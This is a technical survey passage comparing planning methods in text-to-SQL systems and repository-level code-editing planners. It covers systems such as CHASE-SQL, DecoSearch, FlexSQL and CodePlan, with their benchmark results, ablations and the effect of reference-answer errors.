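The selection model made more difference than either style of planning. CHASE-SQL scored 73.0% with Gemini 1.5 Pro on the development questions of BIRD, a benchmark with larger and messier databases than Spider's. Replacing the selection model with a majority vote lowered the score to 68.8%. Removing divide and conquer lowered it only to 71.8%, and removing the query-plan prompt to 72.4%, although the remaining generators could partly make up for the loss. *SIRIUS-SQL* (2026) describes a later selector that combines pairwise judgements with agreement between results.

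Pourreza and colleagues also tested each generator separately, with one query per question and no repairs. Both planning prompts scored about 64%, compared with 57.8% for a plain request to think step by step, but only the planning prompts included worked examples. The generator that used sample queries but no plan scored 67.1%.

*ExCoT* (Zhai, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence for divide and conquer because it compares different styles of reasoning after the same kind of training. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 70B to prefer its own queries that returned the right result over those that did not. Afterwards it scored 68.5% on BIRD with divide-and-conquer reasoning, 65.1% with a short chain of thought and 60.0% with none. Before any of this training, a short chain of thought had reduced its score from 57.4% to 52.6%. Divide and conquer also produces more text per question,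 so some of its lead may come from extra computation.

### DecoSearch's graph of subquestions

CHASE-SQL combines its subqueries into one query before the database runs anything. *DecoSearch* (Schafir, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) runs each subquery separately and passes the result on, but only for questions that seem to need it.

A language model first selects the relevant tables and columns. A model acting as a judge then decides whether to decompose the question, with instructions to prefer a single query. If it chooses a single query and that query runs, the system returns the result immediately. Otherwise, a decomposer writes a dependency graph of subquestions, with placeholders for earlier results. Its prompt includes three similar questions the system has already solved.

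The judge could reasonably go either way on the regional question. Its instructions assign ordinary averages per group to a single query, but they call for decomposition when one step needs a figure calculated in another. A good graph would be:

| Step | Subquestion | Waits for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which customers have at least three orders? | – | A, B, C |
| 2 | How much did each of these customers spend in total? | 1 | 60, 60, 100 |
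| 3 | Which region has the highest average of these totals? | 2 | South |

Without step 2, the graph would go straight from listing the customers to finding the region with the highest average spend among them. Both subquestions would be valid, but the last query could average the orders and return North. The decomposer is instructed to avoid unnecessary steps and to pass on identifiers such as customer IDs, which may make the shorter graph more likely.

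Separate steps do help with some questions. One BIRD question asks how many accidents the driver with the most accidents in the Canadian Grand Prix had. After an attempt with a single query had failed, DecoSearch found the race IDs, then the driver with the most accidents in those races, and then that driver's number of accidents, which was two.

DecoSearch can repair both queries and plans. If the query for a step fails or returns nothing, a model gets one attempt to correct it. If that doesn't work, another model receives the graph, the subquestion and the error, and rewrites the graph, up to three times per question. For example, the decomposer might write a subquestion that looks up each customer's stored lifetime spend when the database doesn't store it. The revised graph could add a step that calculates it from the orders. But a query that averages orders runs normally and returns a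 region, so it triggers neither repair. Schafir and colleagues acknowledge that the system cannot catch such errors.

They removed one component at a time and tested the system on 770 BIRD questions, with the model DeepSeek-V3.

| Version | Accuracy (%) | Correct answers | What the change isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 69.48 | 535 | – |
| Every question decomposed | 58.83 | 453 | The judge's routing |
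| No question decomposed | 68.05 | 524 | Decomposition, including its examples and repairs |
| No plan repair | 68.70 | 529 | Rewriting the graph |
| All tables and columns kept | 67.66 | 521 | Selecting the relevant part of the schema |

Decomposing every question gave 71 fewer correct answers than decomposing none. One likely reason is that errors add up over several queries, and simple questions gain nothing from decomposition to offset them.

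Decomposition with routing gave 11 more correct answers than no decomposition, a difference small enough that some of it may be chance. But most questions were not decomposed, so they could not benefit. In a separate run with GPT-5.4 mini, the judge sent 18.6% of questions to the decomposer. If DeepSeek-V3 sent a similar share, about 143 questions, the net gain on those was around eight percentage points. Some of this gain may come from the three solved examples, which the system does not give the model when it writes a single query.

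Rewriting the graph accounted for six of the 535 correct answers. In the run with GPT-5.4 mini, repairs of either kind succeeded on about 22% of the questions that needed them.

### FlexSQL's varied plans and exploration

DecoSearch selects part of the schema at the start, and a table left out at that point is not added back later. FlexSQL starts with the question, any documents that come with it, and the names of the database's table groups. Its agent can then use tools to list tables and columns, see which values a column contains, search for rows, and run SQL or Python, both while planning and while writing code.

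Pham and colleagues illustrate this with a question about patents in materials science. The phrase "materials science" appears nowhere in the database, but one of the 48 tables has a column of field codes in which MS-01 to MS-09 stand for materials science. The agent finds these codes by listing the column's values. Another system missed the table and returned patents from every field.

The agent writes eight plans in batches and is told to make each batch different from the earlier ones. For the regional question, it might discover that orders have their own delivery region and that some have been refunded. The plans could then differ on which region to use, whether refunds count as spending, and what to average. The agent turns each plan into a program and chooses the most common result. If five of the eight plans average orders, for example, it answers North. Varied plans therefore help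 only if the right reading of the question gets the most votes.

After each program runs, the model reviews the output against the question and the plan. If it finds a mistake in the code, it rewrites the program, up to three times. If it finds that it chose the wrong tables or misread the question, it goes back to the plan and can explore the database again. Unlike DecoSearch, FlexSQL can return to the plan even when a query has run without error, so it could catch the wrong average. But the model would have to notice in review a mistake it missed while planning.

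Pham and colleagues tested the components on the 135 questions of Spider 2.0 that use SQLite, with the open model gpt-oss-120b.

| Version | Majority answer correct (%) | At least one of eight correct (%) | What the change isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 64.4 | 78.5 | – |
| SQL only | 52.6 | 68.9 | The option of writing Python |
| No instruction to vary plans | 55.6 | 83.7 | Deliberate variety |
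| No return to the plan | 61.5 | 80.0 | Backtracking |
| No repairs at all | 57.0 | 79.3 | Backtracking and code repair together |

Every version in the table uses a plan, so the table doesn't measure what planning itself contributes. Even the version without the instruction to vary the plans produces eight of them. Adding that instruction let the majority vote answer 12 more questions correctly, although it reduced the chance that at least one of the eight answers was right. Pham and colleagues suggest that forced variety sometimes leads the model to overcomplicate simple questions. Backtracking increased the number of questions answered correctly by four, and by only two with the smaller gpt-oss-20b.

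Python made the largest difference. In one question, an account balance can never fall below zero. With transactions of +5, −8 and +3, the balance should be 5, 0 and 3, but an ordinary running total gives 5, −3 and 0. Python can compute the correct balance with a short loop, while SQL needs a query that refers to its own previous result. FlexSQL translates a winning Python program back into SQL, but on this question the models that attempted the translation wrote the ordinary running total instead.

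The table does not isolate the effect of exploration either, but two other results bear on it. On the 544 Spider 2.0 questions about databases hosted on the Snowflake cloud platform, 87% of the tables in FlexSQL's first plans were relevant, and the plans included 89% of the tables needed. With the same model, the corresponding figures for CHESS, an older system that selects tables in advance, were 69% and 73%.

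Pham and colleagues also gave FlexSQL's exploration tools and instructions to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its accuracy on the Snowflake questions rose from 57.7% to 66.0%, and the average time per question rose by a third. The original agent could already explore by running queries, so the gain in accuracy came from the more specialised tools, the instructions, or both. Developers can also train a model to explore. *KwaiSQL* (2026) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning to search the schema, examine the data and run queries over several turns, with rewards that depended on the results of its queries.

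## What controlled tests show about planning in SQL generation

Most SQL planners combine a plan with schema search, repairs or voting, so their scores do not show how much the plan contributes. *Rethinking Decomposition* (Liao et al.) presents a system that can run with or without decomposition while almost everything else stays the same.

### Direct and decomposed generation compared

Database experts wrote 100 questions about a database of American bridges, which has six tables and about 1.2 million rows. The questions are split evenly across five levels of difficulty, from sums over a single table to queries that need rankings and common table expressions. In direct generation, one model call turns the question into a query. In decomposition, a manager model splits the question into subquestions, further calls write SQL for each, and a composer merges the pieces into one query.

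The manager was instructed either to split only questions that needed at least two distinct stages of computation (selective decomposition) or to split everything except trivial lookups (forced decomposition). All versions received the same part of the schema, the same validation and up to two repair attempts.

| Accuracy on 100 questions (%) | Direct | Selective | Forced | Questions split (selective / forced) |
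|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90 | 85 | 86 | 36 / 85 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 86 | 85 | 85 | 10 / 72 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83 | 80 | 76 | 23 / 84 |
| GPT-4o mini | 82 | 79 | 73 | 79 / 97 |

Decomposition did worse in every row, even though only the decomposed versions checked whether the subquestions and the final query fitted the request. With every model except GPT-4o, the decomposed versions also switched to a model that had done better in the direct test if the composer's first attempt failed these checks.

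The scoring method used in the table requires the right column names, which accounts for some of the losses. When the researchers matched columns by their values and allowed a 5% numerical tolerance, GPT-4.1 scored 89% with both direct generation and selective decomposition, and 87% with forced decomposition. GPT-4o mini still lost five points when forced to decompose.

Liao and colleagues tested statistical significance only for GPT-4.1 mini. With forced decomposition, the system got five questions right that it had got wrong when answering directly, and got six wrong that it had got right. They used McNemar's test, which ignores the 89 questions with the same outcome under both methods and checks whether the other 11 split more unevenly than expected by chance. Six to five is the most even split possible, so there is no sign of a difference. But the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss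 of 7.5 percentage points to a gain of 5.5, so the experiment cannot rule out a modest benefit. If the two methods' outcomes differed this often, a study would need roughly 2,200 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of two points.

The results by difficulty are even less certain, because one question is worth five points at each level. On the hardest level, GPT-4o fell from 80% to 70% with either form of decomposition. GPT-4.1 mini rose from 60% to 65% when forced to decompose and fell to 55% with selective decomposition. Splitting questions cannot explain that fall, because the ten questions that the selective manager split were all one level below the hardest. GPT-4.1 mini's rise is a single question, which is weak support for Liao and colleagues' suggestion that decomposition may help weaker models with complex queries.

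The slowdown from planning is clearer. With GPT-4.1 mini, answering a question directly took 6.1 seconds, compared with 12.8 with selective decomposition and 20.3 with forced decomposition. Selective decomposition took about twice as long as answering directly even though it split only one question in ten, presumably because the manager had to process every question first.

To find out where decomposition goes wrong, annotators checked 258 subquestions that GPT-4.1 mini had written for 82 questions. For 76 of the 82, every subquestion was valid. Liao and colleagues infer that most errors arise later, when the models write the SQL and combine it. They may be right, but the annotators counted a subquestion as valid if it was a relevant and logical step, and a plan can lack a necessary step even when all its steps are valid, as in the shop example.

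A second experiment tested Claude models on two BIRD databases. On 30 questions about California schools, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 50.0% without decomposition and 43.3% with either form of it. On 32 questions about a financial database, it scored 62.5% without decomposition, 50.0% with selective decomposition and 53.1% with forced decomposition. Decomposition helped the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 only on the schools database, and only when Sonnet could redo Haiku's failed compositions. The gain was two questions.

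These results don't settle whether planning helps current systems. The OpenAI models tested are old and do not reason before they answer. GPT-4o missed only ten bridge questions without decomposition, which left little room for improvement, and with only six tables, a model has little need to plan where to look. The researchers also tested only one kind of decomposition, in which the system writes SQL for each subquestion separately. A model could instead read the subquestions and write a single query.

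### Plans as context for a single query

Tai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Chain of Thought Style Prompting for Text-to-SQL*, compared two ways of using subquestions with OpenAI's Codex model on 1,034 Spider questions. In least-to-most prompting, the model lists subquestions and then writes SQL for each in turn, ending with the original question. In the researchers' own method, the model lists the subquestions and then writes only the final query, all in one response.

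Codex scored 63.2% with no intermediate steps, 66.0% with least-to-most prompting and 67.4% when it wrote the subquestions and the SQL in a single response. The last two scores differ by less than the spread that Tai and colleagues report for either method. The subquestions therefore seem to have helped this model a little, while solving them one after another seems to have required more computation without improving accuracy. When the model also named the relevant tables and columns for each subquestion, accuracy was 68.4%.

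More detailed reasoning, in which Codex first described each clause of the query in the order a database would execute it, lowered its score to 56.8%, largely because mistakes in the description carried over into the SQL. The similar query-plan prompt in CHASE-SQL worked well with the stronger Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the drop may be partly due to the older model.

A plan can also come from a different model. In *BAPPA*, Ahmed, Ahasan and colleagues (2025) had reasoning models write step-by-step plans for 20 open models, which then wrote the SQL. The tests used 500 questions from BIRD Mini-Dev, a subset of BIRD's development questions, and the same 1,034 from Spider. The table shows six of the 20 models. In the columns with plans, each model received two plans, one from QwQ-32B and one from a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

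| Accuracy (%) | BIRD, no plan | BIRD, two plans | Spider, no plan | Spider, two plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 13B | 5.2 | 30.8 | 9.9 | 56.2 |
| Granite 3.2 8B | 31.6 | 48.2 | 58.9 | 68.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.2 | 45.8 | 62.0 | 67.5 |
| StarCoder 15B | 31.6 | 26.6 | 62.4 | 47.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 49.6 | 44.8 | 75.3 | 65.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.4 | 56.4 | 78.9 | 71.7 |

CodeLlama 13B gained the most, but without a plan it often wrote malformed SQL. On BIRD, 17 of the 20 models improved with the two plans. The exceptions were StarCoder and the two larger Qwen2.5-Coder models, all trained specifically for code.

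Much of the improvement comes from the planners' own ability to write SQL. QwQ-32B scored 47.6% on BIRD and the DeepSeek model 42.4% when they wrote the queries themselves. With both plans, only the two larger Gemma models beat QwQ's own score by more than a point, and both had already beaten it without a plan. In most other cases, asking QwQ for the query directly would have worked about as well or better.

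A plan from a weaker model can lower accuracy. On Spider, the two planners scored 63.0% and 69.3% by themselves, and their plans lowered Gemma 3 27B's accuracy from 78.9% to 71.7%. On BIRD, plans from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, which scored 15.4% by itself, lowered the accuracy of 19 of the 20 models. Ahmed and colleagues write that large planners consistently improve accuracy, but their Spider results contradict this.

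With the plans, Gemma gained four points on BIRD and also beat the planners. This is the best sign that a plan can add something neither model has alone. However, Ahmed and colleagues report the best of several runs, and the planners could write up to 8,192 tokens while Gemma was limited to 1,024, so the gain may partly come from luck and extra computation.

### Reasoning against exploration

If a planner is given only table and column names, even long reasoning may not reveal how the database stores "state special school". The BIRD benchmark normally supplies such facts in hints written by experts. In *DIVER*, Nan, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o on BIRD without the hints, and it scored 32.1%.

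DIVER tries to find the missing facts itself. GPT-4o splits the question into clauses, each with one thing to look up, and then uses tools to list a column's values, search for similar values or read a column's description. It writes a thought before each tool call and uses each result to choose the next call. It then turns its findings into a hint for whichever model writes the SQL. GPT-4o scored 43.0% when it wrote SQL using its own hints.

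The researchers then removed the thoughts, the tool calls or both. They used 154 BIRD questions, with a fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter model writing the SQL.

| Correct answers out of 154 | Without exploration | With exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Without written reasoning | 47 (30.5%) | 73 (47.4%) |
| With written reasoning | 50 (32.5%) | 75 (48.7%) |

Exploration added 25 or 26 correct answers, and reasoning added two or three. Reasoning also cut the average number of exploration rounds from 3.3 to 2.4. Splitting the question into clauses appears to help too, although removing this step lowered scores by at most a little over two points. DIVER uses the clauses as a list of things to look up, so it has no partial queries that could be merged badly.

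The additional information can lower accuracy on easy databases. When GPT-4o used DIN-SQL's prompts on Spider, DIVER's longer hints reduced its accuracy from 82.9% to 79.4%.

Agents have much more to explore in large databases. *AgentSM* (2026) describes a standard coding agent on Spider 2.0-Lite, a version of Spider 2.0 that uses several database systems. The agent spent most of its steps analysing schemas and repeatedly issued exploratory queries. A plan could save some of these steps, but so could a record of what earlier runs had found, which is what *AgentSM* uses.

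### The agent that scored 94%

People can also do much of the exploring in advance. *A Semantic-Layer-Mediated Agent for Natural Language to SQL over Heterogeneous Enterprise Databases* (Kim, Khoeurn and Yoon, 2026) describes an agent that relies on a semantic layer, a curated map from business terms to the tables and columns behind them. Each entry has a readable name, a description and the exact database expression. The layer also records how to join the tables, and it can define calculations, such as "total spend per customer" for the shop, so that models wouldn't have to work out what to add up.

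The agent answers a question in a loop.

1. It lists the terms in the relevant part of the layer.
2. It writes a short structured query using those terms, such as a quantity, a filter and a grouping.
3. A conventional program translates this into SQL and returns the SQL with a five-row preview.
4. The agent notes the real table and column names and repeats steps 2 and 3 for other parts of the question.
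5. It writes the final SQL itself, adding whatever the structured queries cannot express, and runs it.

With Gemini 3 Pro, the agent correctly answered 515 of the 547 questions (94.15%) in Spider 2.0-Snow, the version hosted on Snowflake. According to Khoeurn, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?*, it led the leaderboard by February 2026 and was third by June.

An earlier copy of XLANG Lab's official leaderboard for the *Spider 2.0* benchmark shows how much scores depend on the system around the model. DeepSeek-R1 scored 10.55% in XLANG Lab's basic agent and 63.80% in another system. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 24.50% in the basic agent without extended thinking and 24.31% with it, a difference of one question. DIN-SQL, which uses fixed decomposition stages, solved no questions with GPT-4o.

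The 94.15% does not measure planning, because the agent works step by step and never writes an explicit plan. As Kim and colleagues acknowledge, the agent also has knowledge about each database that systems without a semantic layer lack. People wrote the layers for the benchmark's own databases, so the descriptions in them could come to contain the answers to known questions. Kim and colleagues name this risk and recommend reviewing the descriptions, but they do not test the agent on databases outside the benchmark.

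The model's internal reasoning matters too. Kim and colleagues report that accuracy fell substantially without extended thinking, though they give no figure. Khoeurn and colleagues later turned thinking off, and their agent scored 80.0% on the 135 questions that come from SQLite databases, compared with 97.0% for the original agent. The later study also used a newer Gemini model and ran the queries in SQLite instead of Snowflake, so thinking may not explain the whole difference.

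Khoeurn and colleagues wanted to know whether the agent needs the program that translates its structured queries. Removing the translator takes away two things, the translation and the agent's only view of the real table and column names. They therefore added a version with a simple lookup, which returns the table and column behind each term but writes no SQL. If *A* is the success rate with the translator, *S* with the lookup and *C* with neither, then

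*A* − *C* = (*A* − *S*) + (*S* − *C*).

The first bracket is the effect of translating when the agent has the same names either way, and the second is the effect of having the names. These results are for Gemini 3.1 Pro, from three runs of each version on 332 questions from Spider 2.0-Lite.

| Success rate (%) | Translator (*A*) | Lookup (*S*) | Neither (*C*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQLite, 135 questions | 80.0 | 88.4 | 76.8 |
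| BigQuery, 197 questions | 64.8 | 83.1 | 58.2 |
| SQLite with meaningless names | 79.0 | 87.4 | 22.2 |

On BigQuery, Google's cloud database, removing the translator lowered the score by 6.6 points, which was not statistically significant. The translator's net benefit was small because having the names added 24.9 points, but translating lost 18.3. When the names were meaningless and the model could not guess them, the lookup did better than the translator, which had seemed indispensable. The lookup also did better with two smaller models.

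The translator hurt performance mainly because the agent spent effort on structured queries and then wrote the final SQL itself. On BigQuery, it reused the translator's output in only about 10 of 197 questions per run. Decomposition adds similar extra work when a model has to write partial queries before the final one. All the versions in the translator study kept the layer's terms and descriptions, so the study does not show how much the layer as a whole contributes.

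When Khoeurn and colleagues ran the same version twice on the SQLite questions, about a fifth of the answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, although the overall success rate moved by no more than 2.2 points. A difference of a few points between two single runs is therefore weak evidence that a plan, or any other component, helps.

### Errors in the reference answers

Execution accuracy is also reliable only if the reference queries are correct. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found errors in 263 of 498 BIRD Mini-Dev examples (52.8%) and in 76 of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow examples with public reference queries (62.8%). Another version of the audit, *Text-to-SQL Benchmarks are Broken* (Jin, Choi and colleagues), reports an error rate of 66.1% for Spider 2.0-Snow.

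An AI agent tested each reference query against the database and flagged possible errors. Two researchers then checked each flag independently, and the team looked for similar errors elsewhere. One BIRD question is about enrolment in grades 1 to 12, but the reference query uses a column that includes kindergarten. The audit also counted ambiguous questions and unstated formatting requirements as errors, so a flawed example does not always lead to a wrong score.

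Jin, Zhu and colleagues took 100 BIRD development questions, corrected the 48 with errors and retested 16 systems. On average, 16.4 answers per system changed from wrong to right and 8.0 from right to wrong. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first. Other systems moved by as many as nine places, and the new ranking correlated only weakly with the old one (0.32, where 1 means the same order).

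The errors can favour one system over another, whereas errors that affected every system equally would mostly add noise and shrink real differences. In several reference queries, the annotators forgot to remove duplicates before counting. CHESS removed them and lost points for it, while a model fine-tuned on BIRD made the same mistake as the annotators on two of these questions and got credit.

This makes small gains on BIRD hard to interpret. Decomposition gave DecoSearch 11 more correct answers out of 770, and divide and conquer raised CHASE-SQL's score by 1.2 points. Correcting the references could enlarge either gain or reverse it. Gemma's four-point gain in *BAPPA* amounts to 20 answers on BIRD Mini-Dev itself, which has 263 flawed examples. DIVER's gain from exploration is much larger, so faulty references are less likely to account for it, although correcting references changed CHESS's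 score by 19 points.

The two BIRD databases that Liao and colleagues used also contain errors. On the California schools questions, Claude Sonnet's score with direct generation rose from 50.0% to 76.7% when a language-model judge accepted answers that strict comparison had rejected. By the judge's scoring, direct generation still got one more question right than selective decomposition and four more than forced decomposition. The audit did not cover the bridge questions, which experts had written and checked for the study.

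Jin, Zhu and colleagues audited a version of Spider 2.0-Snow that predates the maintainers' October 2025 update to the reference queries. Their 62.8% figure therefore does not apply directly to the later score of 94.15%, and the audit does not show how many of the errors remain.

### Which models and queries gain from a separate plan

Planning helps most when a model that writes SQL poorly receives plans from a much better model. Even then, having the better model write the query is often simpler and no less accurate. Models that already write good SQL gain little from plans, and a plan from a weaker model can make their queries worse. Planning for itself doesn't help a weak model either, since GPT-4o mini lost more from forced decomposition than any other model in the bridge test.

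Planning is most likely to help queries in which one step needs a result that another step has to compute first, and is unlikely to help simple queries much. When DecoSearch decomposed only the questions that seemed to need it, the gain on those questions may have been around eight points. The hardest bridge questions did not show a comparable gain, but there were only 20 of them.

If the difficulty lies in unfamiliar names or values, the agent should look them up before committing to a plan. A list of things to look up may be all the planning it needs at that stage. A written plan could still help a current reasoning model keep track of a long search on a large database, but none of these studies tested this in a fair comparison with repeated runs and corrected questions.

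## How repository-level planners coordinate edits across files

Unlike writing a SQL query, which leaves the database unchanged, editing a function can break code in other files, so one edit often makes others necessary. *CodePlan* (Bairi, Sonwane and colleagues, 2023) describes a planner that works out these further edits as it goes. The paper's example is a C# program that uses a library for complex numbers. The library's function `create_complex` used to return a pair of numbers. In the new version, it also takes a dictionary of metadata and returns an object of a new type, `Complex`.

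| Code | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| `create_complex`, in the library | Takes two numbers and returns them as a pair | Takes two numbers and a dictionary and returns a `Complex` object |
| `func`, in `Create.cs` | Calls `create_complex` and returns the pair along with a dictionary | Passes the dictionary to `create_complex` and returns the `Complex` object |
| `process`, in `Process.cs` | Calls `func` and reads the numbers as `c[0][0]` and `c[0][1]` | Calls `func` and reads the numbers as `c.real` and `c.imag` |

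`process` never calls `create_complex`, so a search for that name would not find it, but it has to change because `func` now returns something different. If `func` had unpacked the new object and kept returning the old pair and dictionary, `process` could have stayed as it was. The later edits therefore depend partly on how the model writes the earlier ones, so a planner can't list them all with confidence at the start.

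### The CodePlan algorithm

CodePlan starts with a repository *R*, a language model *L*, a final check Θ such as a build, and a set of seed edits. A seed edit is a block of code with an instruction for changing it. The aim is to find a chain of edits *P*, made up of the seed edits and others derived from them, such that the repository passes the check afterwards:

Θ(ExecuteEdits(*L*, *R*, *P*)) = True.

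The program keeps a dependency graph and a plan graph. In the dependency graph, the nodes are blocks of code such as methods, classes, fields and import statements. Labelled edges show how the blocks relate, for example that one method calls or overrides another. In the plan graph, each node is an edit, with a block, an instruction and a status of pending or completed. An edge from one edit to another records why the first made the second necessary.

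1. CodePlan builds the dependency graph and adds the seed edits to the plan graph as pending.
2. It picks a pending edit and extracts the code to change. For a method, it keeps the full text of the method but only the declarations of the rest of the class.
3. It gathers context: related code, such as the methods that this block calls, and the earlier edits that led to this one, with the reason for each link.
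4. The model receives the instruction, the context and the code, and returns new code or the answer "No changes."
5. CodePlan merges the new code into the repository, classifies what has changed and updates the dependency graph.
6. It looks up which other blocks the change may affect, adds them to the plan graph as pending and marks the current edit as completed. It then goes back to step 2 if any edits are pending.
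7. When nothing is pending, it runs the final check. Any errors become the seed edits of a new round. If there are none, it stops.

Step 6 is a change-impact analysis, and it follows fixed rules. Let Rel(*D*, *M*, *r*) be the set of blocks linked to method *M* by relation *r* in the dependency graph *D*. If the signature of *M* changes, meaning its name, parameters or return type, the affected blocks include

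Rel(*D*, *M*, CalledBy) ∪ Rel(*D*, *M*, Overrides) ∪ Rel(*D*, *M*, OverriddenBy).

CodePlan also adds any override relations that appear only after the edit. If only the body of method *M* changes, CodePlan counts its callers as affected only when the edit touches an object they can also reach. A new field affects the constructors of its class, which may have to initialise it, and that class's superclasses and subclasses.

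The formula uses the graph from before the edit because the edit can break links between files. In the rename from `get_price` to `unit_price`, once `prices.py` has been edited, `cart.py` calls a function that no longer exists, so a fresh analysis would lose the link between the two files. CodePlan keeps the old link until it has dealt with `cart.py`.

For the complex-number task, the only seed edit is to `func`, and the two graphs develop as follows.

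| Moment | Dependency graph | Plan graph |
|---|---|---|
| Start | `process` calls `func`, which calls `create_complex` | `func` pending |
| The model has rewritten `func` | The same calls; `func` now returns `Complex` | `func` completed; `process` pending, because it calls `func` |
| The model has rewritten `process` | The same calls; `process` now reads `real` and `imag` | `func` and `process` completed |
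| The build has run | Unchanged | No errors, so no new seed edits |

The edit to `process` adds nothing to the plan because it doesn't change the method's signature. The method only prints its results, so the edit doesn't affect the method's callers.

### Six repositories and GPT-4

Bairi and colleagues tested CodePlan with a 2023 version of GPT-4. In two proprietary C# repositories, CodePlan had to replace an old logging framework with a new one, and in a public C# repository it had to switch to a different testing framework. For three public Python repositories, the researchers took a change the developers had made, applied the first one or two edits, and had CodePlan work out the rest. The complete changes involved between 2 and 97 files.

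The baseline also used GPT-4, started from the same seed edits, and gathered context in the same way as CodePlan, so the main difference was how each system found the next place to edit. After the seed edits, the baseline ran the final check (the build for C#, the type checker Pyright for Python) and gave the model each error message with the code at that location. A repository passed if it satisfied the check and the edits were correct when compared with the developers' own.

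| Repository | Seed edits | Further edits needed | Missed by CodePlan | Missed by error repair | Passed with CodePlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging 1 (C#) | 41 | 110 | 0 | 69 | Yes |
| Logging 2 (C#) | 63 | 375 | 0 | 101 | Yes |
| Testing framework (C#) | 42 | 16 | 0 | 6 | Yes |
| Python 1 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 5 | No |
| Python 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | Yes |
| Python 3 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | Yes |

Five of the six repositories passed with CodePlan, and none did with error repair. The two logging migrations needed a second round because the first left four build errors in one and six in the other. On the first Python repository, error repair with Pyright's strict setting did as well as CodePlan. In the published version of the paper, Bairi and colleagues report that five of seven repositories passed with CodePlan and none with the baselines.

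The plan did not achieve this when the researchers ran CodePlan on the first logging repository without giving the model related code or earlier edits. Error repair is a useful third case because it had that context but no plan.

| Logging 1, 151 blocks to change | Blocks missed | Blocks changed unnecessarily | Build errors at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan and context | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plan without context | 30 | 54 | 69 |
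| Context without a plan | 69 | 13 | 46 |

Without context, the model often reached the right method but left it unchanged. It also wrote new versions of methods and properties that already existed elsewhere in the repository. Extra rounds increased the number of build errors from 34 to 69.

These are good results for 2023, but six repositories are a small sample, and the researchers identified the seed edits by hand from the finished changes. The baseline was also weak because it could not search the repository, whereas a current coding agent can search for a function's callers before it edits anything. The experiment shows that dependency analysis finds more of the necessary edits than error messages do, but it does not show that an agent with a plan outperforms one without.

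### Errors that mislead and errors that never appear

Repairing compiler errors can undo the change it is supposed to complete. Suppose a derived class overrides a base class method, `Initialize`, that takes a `LegacyLogger`. The seed edit makes the derived version take a `ModernLogger`, so the signatures no longer match and the compiler reports an error in the derived class. The easiest fix is to change `ModernLogger` back to `LegacyLogger`, which lets the program build but reverses the migration. CodePlan's rule for signatures instead directs the next edit to the base class, and the model's context for that edit includes the earlier edit that made it necessary.

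Many necessary edits cause no error when they are omitted. In the second Python repository, the seed edit gave a function a new parameter with a default value, so the old calls remained legal, although the developers later changed them. In the third, a function began to expect an extra entry, `api_endpoint`, in a dictionary that its callers supply. Pyright reported nothing in either case. In the C# testing repository, the constructor had to set a new field. Leaving the field empty did not break the build, so error repair missed the constructor and, as a result, everything that called it.

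Static analysis also misses some dependencies. In the rename task, the dependency graph would have no edge to `report.py`, because the function's name does not appear there in full, so CodePlan would not plan an edit to that file. A type checker would probably not report an error either, which is a reason to use the test suite as the final check. Bairi and colleagues name other gaps, such as configuration files, which are not in the graph, and code that relies on a list being sorted. Python is harder to analyse than C# because its code often doesn't declare types. *EA-Graph* (2026) adds that such graphs treat a lookup table as a single item. If a developer changes one price in a table, the graph cannot show which behaviour depends on that price.

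The analysis can also flag code that needs no edit. It finds code that a change may affect, but many callers of a changed function can stay as they are. CodePlan lets the model decide whether to edit the flagged code, which is why the prompt allows the answer "No changes."

### What the program plans and what the model plans

In CodePlan, an ordinary program chooses where to edit next and which earlier edits to show the model, and determines when the work is finished. The model writes the new code. It receives only the path of edits that led to the current block, not the whole plan graph, and it cannot skip a pending edit without reading the code.

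The model still influences the plan, because its edits determine which blocks CodePlan adds. The researchers tested this by replacing GPT-4 with Coeditor, a smaller model trained to edit code. With the same planning rules, Coeditor missed one edit in each of two Python repositories where GPT-4 had missed none. This can happen, for example, when the model creates a value inside a function instead of adding a parameter for it. The function's signature then stays the same, so CodePlan doesn't add its callers to the plan.

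CodePlan therefore falls between the two styles of planning. Its plan is explicit, because CodePlan records every pending edit before the model makes it. But the plan is never complete in advance, and CodePlan extends it after successful edits as well as after failed checks. The full-plan-first agents that Otani and colleagues tested replanned only when a call failed, and most of the edits in the last few examples would not have triggered replanning.

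### Impact analysis as a tool for the agent

Newer systems tend to give an agent the results of an impact analysis and let it decide what to do. *TDAD* (2026) describes a program that links each test in a Python repository to the code it exercises and writes the links to a text file. The agent searches this file to find which tests to run after an edit.

*StateHarness* (Zou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar addition to Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 5. Before the agent changes a function's signature or deletes a source file, the harness searches for callers, tests and documentation that the change may affect. The agent inspects these and notes which still need work. The harness also stores the agent's findings in files, reminds it to update them, and occasionally starts a separate session to look for evidence the agent has overlooked.

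The researchers compared this system with plain Claude Code on sequences of refactoring tasks from RefactorBench and counted how often the agent correctly updated the surrounding code.

| Correct follow-up (%) | Claude Code | With StateHarness |
|---|---|---|
| Imports | 82.7 | 94.4 |
| Calls | 93.3 | 93.3 |
| Documentation | 90.9 | 100.0 |

CodePlan's analysis is mainly meant to find affected calls, yet the score for calls did not change here. Sonnet 5 may already find most callers without help, in which case the remaining mistakes have other causes. Zou and colleagues tested only the whole package, so the gains in imports and documentation could come from the search, the notes or the reminders. The share of task sequences completed in full rose from 29.4% to 35.3%, which could be a difference of only one sequence out of 17.

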